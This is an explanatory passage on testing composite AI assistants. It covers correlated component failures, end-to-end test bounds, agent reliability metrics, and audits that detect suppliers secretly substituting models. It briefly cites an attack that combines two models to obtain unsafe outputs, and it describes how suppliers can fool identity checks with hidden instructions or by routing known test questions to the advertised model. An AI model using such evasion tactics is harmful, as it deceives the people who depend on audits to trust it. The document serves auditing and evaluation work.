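Suppose an assistant has three known components in series, with success rates of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97. Their product is 0.941, but the assistant succeeds on only 900 of 1,000 complete tasks. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the 95% confidence interval for the assistant's success rate runs from about 0.88 to 0.92, which excludes 0.941. With 90 successes in 100 tasks, the interval would run from about 0.82 to 0.95, and the difference could be due to chance.

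Overlap between the three components' failures can't explain the gap either. Their failure probabilities add up to 0.06, so the three in series would succeed on at least 94% of tasks, however their failures overlapped. Assuming the components and the system were tested on the same mix of requests, either something else is also failing or at least one known component does worse in the system than it did alone.

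A hidden fourth component with a success rate of 0.956 would account for the gap if it failed independently of the others. Without that assumption, its failure rate could be anywhere from 4%, if no task had more than one component failure, to 10%, if the hidden component also failed on every task that a known component got wrong. Dependence between failures can't account for the gap by itself, but it affects the failure rate we infer for the hidden component.

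The figures would fit equally well if components had become less competent inside the system. The third component might succeed on 92.8% of tasks there instead of 97%, or all three might have lost about 1.5 percentage points each. The assistant could also be failing a requirement that no component test covers, as the maintenance assistant did when it retrieved a superseded procedure.

Records of the known components' outputs can distinguish these explanations, which the success rates alone can't do. If graders find that all three outputs were right on 45 of the 100 failed tasks, something else caused those 45 failures. If the third component failed on 70 of the 1,000 tasks instead of the expected 30, it has lost competence. A system that matched the prediction of 0.941 could still have hidden components, because a hidden checker might correct about as many errors as another hidden part adds.

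### Two suppliers that share a model

Suppose the insurer buys document readers from two suppliers and has an employee settle any disagreement. A misreading then gets through only if both readers fail. One reader fails on 5% of claims and the other on 6%. If they fail independently, both fail on 0.3% of claims.

The second supplier then switches to the same base model as the first without telling anyone, and its reader's failure rate, when tested alone, falls to 5%. But Bhardwaj and colleagues found that when at least one of two copies of a model failed, both failed 90% of the time. If the same held for the two readers, both would fail on 4.7% of claims, about 16 times as many as before. That experiment used other tasks and agents that passed work to each other, so these figures are only an illustration.

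The insurer could discover the problem without knowing which models the suppliers use, by running both readers on the same claims and counting the claims on which both fail. But a count from before the switch would be badly out of date, and the second reader's improved score would give the insurer no reason to repeat it.

Models bought from different companies can still make the same mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found when they compared wrong answers from Google's and Writer's models.

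### When component evidence carries upward

Military planners face the same problem on a larger scale, because they want agents to gather intelligence, propose plans and allocate forces. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly from the US, UK and NATO, and asked what each practice assumes about the system under test. They also interviewed about a dozen experts.

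Engineers usually test in stages. They test the components, then small assemblies, then the complete system, and at each stage they examine only what is new. Richard and colleagues argue that this works under two conditions:

- A component's behaviour in its own test must remain a reliable guide to its behaviour inside the system, so that any departure is limited and engineers can trace it to the way they joined the parts.
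- Engineers must be able to work out the system's behaviour from the behaviour of its components and their specified interactions.

Both conditions are plausible when engineers fix the interface between two components in advance, because testers can then check each component against it. Between agents, the interface is often whatever text one agent writes and the next one interprets. An agent then receives inputs that its testers never tried, and nobody has specified the interactions that would determine the system's behaviour.

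The paper describes four ways evidence about components can then mislead. An error can gain authority as each agent passes it on. The way the agents are connected can matter as much as the agents themselves. The assembly can behave in ways that nobody can trace to one component. Outputs that are valid separately can contradict one another. In the paper's example of this last problem, three agents plan supplies, strikes and intelligence collection for the same campaign. Each plan is sound on its own, but the plans may assume different positions and timings for the same forces, and the conflict appears only when another agent combines them.

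Evidence that each component is safe may not show that the whole system is safe either. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two models, although attacking either model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time.

Even when testers run the whole assembly, they have to measure how much results vary between repeated runs before they can tell whether a change to the team made any difference. Richard and colleagues cite a finding that seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents reported effects smaller than this variation.

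Test evidence can also become invalid without a software update. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent maintains a picture of ships and aircraft at sea while officers come and go. It gives each new officer its earlier inferences along with the actual observations, without marking which is which. The software version stays the same, so the usual rules don't require a retest, yet the accumulated memory has changed how the system behaves. Freezing the memory would keep the test results valid but remove the function the navy wanted.

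Richard and colleagues inferred these problems from the properties of agents and from published descriptions of test methods, without running experiments on command systems. Classified programmes may already deal with some of the gaps. The argument is also weaker for systems with rigid interfaces. The claims assistant's calculator receives a few numbers in a fixed format, so its test results should carry over well. An agent that reads another agent's free-text summary of a claim is much closer to the military case.

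The paper proposes making narrower claims. One kind relies on rules that a separate program enforces before an action takes effect. For example, the insurer could route every payment through a simple program that blocks amounts over $5,000 until an employee approves them. The insurer could then claim that the assistant never makes a larger payment without approval, whatever models are hidden inside it. This claim depends only on that program and on the assistant having no other way to pay, but it doesn't cover whether smaller payments are correct.

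### What end-to-end tests can replace

Testing the complete assistant covers every hidden component and every dependence between components, so it can replace the separate success rates, the structure function and the assumptions about shared failures. The difficulty is that this requires many tests.

If the assistant's failure probability is p, the chance that n independent tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

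(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. After 300 tests without a failure, the insurer can claim a failure probability below about 1%. Claiming a probability below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, about 4,700 if one test fails, and about 6,300 if two fail.

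An assistant has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure probability were 0.05%, half the target, it would pass all 3,000 tests only 22% of the time. At 0.01%, it would pass them all 74% of the time.

The bound applies only to the version of the assistant and the mix of requests that the insurer tested. Suppose 30 of the 3,000 tests, or 1%, were storm claims. All 30 succeeded, but that shows only that the failure probability on storm claims is below about 10%. If a storm then raised storm claims to half of all claims, the assistant's overall failure probability could be nearly 5%, about 50 times the limit the insurer thought it had established.

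The assistant's memory causes a further problem. If every test starts with an empty memory, the results don't cover an assistant that has accumulated three months of notes. If the tests share one memory, a single wrong note can affect many of them, so they are not independent and the formula doesn't apply. The insurer could instead give each of many copies of the assistant its own realistic history and test each copy once, but this would cost much more.

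### Other measurements from the outside

Testers without access to a system's components can still learn much more about it than its failure probability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* defines twelve measures in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

Outcome consistency shows whether repeated runs of the same task give the same result. If the agent succeeds on a share p of the runs of a task, its score on that task is

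(2p − 1)²

The final score is the average over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth scores 1. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task scores 0.64, although both are right equally often. This difference could help explain the gap above, because failures that recur on the same claims point to a particular kind of request. Testers need many runs per task, because an agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0 but would score 0.2 on average with only five.

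Three further consistency measures compare runs by their mix of actions, the order of those actions, and their use of resources such as time and money.

The robustness measures divide accuracy under altered conditions by normal accuracy, capped at 1. Testers make tools time out or return errors, reword the instructions, or change details of the environment, such as the order of fields in a reply. If the claims assistant's success rate falls from 0.90 to 0.72 when testers rename a field, its score for that test is 0.8. This gives the insurer a rough idea of how much an unannounced format change by a supplier might lower the success rate.

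Testers measure predictability by checking whether answers the agent states with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. A third score combines the two properties. To score safety, they multiply the chance of breaking a rule by the average severity of the violations and subtract the result from 1. The paper leaves safety out of the overall score because an average could hide rare disasters. An agent that does the worst possible harm in 1% of tasks still scores 0.99 for safety.

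Across 15 models tested on two benchmarks, overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy improved much more. The overall reliability score averages different kinds of quantities, so an insurer can't read it as a share of claims or multiply the scores of several components. The individual measures are more useful for deciding what to investigate.

### Detecting a change of model

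*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that suppliers can easily defeat simple checks of whether they are running the model they advertise. When asked to identify themselves, models usually gave only their family and developer, and a hidden instruction could make them give another name. Classifiers trained to tell a model's text from that of a compressed, cheaper version were right 49% to 52% of the time, no better than guessing. A dishonest supplier could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the advertised model.

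Later tests are more sensitive. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes one for models whose weights are public. The auditor runs a copy of the advertised model and scores how surprising each of the service's responses would be if that model had written it. Honest services use different settings, which tend to shift all the scores together, while a substitute model adds individual responses that stand out. The method adjusts for the overall shift, then counts the responses that are still very surprising. On 26 honest services, it raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of audits.

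The table shows how often an audit of 200 responses detected that a service advertising Qwen3.8-27B was sending some requests to another model. The researchers simulated these mixtures by combining real responses from the substitute models with responses they generated with the advertised model.

| Substitute | 5% of requests | 10% of requests | 25% of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
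| Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside supplier | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows show the same model from different suppliers. The audit usually detected one supplier's version when that version handled a tenth of requests, but it never detected the other's. An audit that finds no substitution is therefore weak evidence that none has occurred.

A small substitution can matter a lot if the insurer needs a very low failure rate. Sending 5% of requests to a model that fails on 5% of them adds 0.25 percentage points to the failure probability, which is more than twice a target of 0.1%.

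*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check whether a service is running the model it advertises when the model's weights are secret. The audit asks the service to make arbitrary choices, such as picking a letter, a number or a colour, because different models favour different answers. It asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers to each question from a trusted source. The researchers tested every pairing of 16 models, with one advertised and another answering all the requests. For the four advertised models they examined in detail, the audit was right more than 99.5% of the time and cost less than five cents.

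A change of settings can also trigger an alarm, and Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the test alone can't distinguish this from a change of model. Either may be a reason for the insurer to retest.

#### What auditors have found

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 services from ten providers for more than four months. Every hour they sent each service the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it gave to the most likely next tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so they looked for large, lasting shifts. They found 37 suspected changes in 29 services, or 0.86 per service per year.

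At that average rate, an assistant that relies on three services would have one of them change about every four and a half months, and each change could make its 3,000 clean tests out of date. The rate ranged from 2.2 changes a year at Fireworks to none in 19 OpenAI services. Some changes may have been to hardware or software rather than the model, and no provider confirmed any of them. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

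This kind of monitoring costs about 14 cents a year for a service priced like GPT-4.1. But only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, returned the probabilities required for it.

The evidence of outright misrepresentation comes from unofficial resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested 24 model services sold by three resellers, and 11 failed an identity check based on their responses. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of questions on a medical test correctly through Google's own service, but the resellers' versions answered only about 37% correctly. Zhang and colleagues caution that such checks can support a suspicion that a model was substituted but can't prove it, and that their results don't apply to other resellers.

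All these methods need either a named model to compare with or regular access to a model's raw outputs. A document reader that accepts images and returns a form may offer neither. Its buyer can still send it the same set of claims every week and check whether the results change, though this will detect only changes that affect the results for those claims.

### Disclosure and retesting

An insurer would have less to infer if suppliers told it what they run and when they change it. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires most providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build those models into their own systems, and to keep it up to date. This duty is owed to the company that builds the system, so an insurer that buys a finished document reader may have to get the same information by contract. The contract could also require the supplier to give notice before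 a change and to keep the old version available while the insurer tests the new one.

Disclosure helps only if it is true. Cai and colleagues discuss trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that could let a supplier prove which model is running. This would work only if suppliers adopted them, and proving which model is running would not show how well that model does the insurer's task.

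Some changes need more scrutiny than others. US medical-device rules let a manufacturer get a limited range of future modifications approved in advance. An insurer could similarly agree that a supplier may fix small bugs after a short test, but that a new base model requires new joint tests with the other components.

Richard and colleagues favour a stricter rule for teams of agents, under which adding an agent or reorganising the team reopens the approval of the whole system. Testing only the new agent would not be enough, because the other agents will now read what it writes. Pan and colleagues extend retesting to systems that modify themselves, and treat each change a system keeps as a new version to be tested.

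Memory changes too gradually for a rule about versions to catch the changes. Richard and colleagues therefore suggest keeping a frozen copy of the approved system, with its original memory, and regularly giving it a sample of the live requests. If the working system's answers drift from the copy's, its accumulated memory may be the reason. The insurer can make such a copy only if its suppliers let it keep using the same model versions. Otherwise, both systems change together when a supplier updates its model, and the comparison may show no difference.
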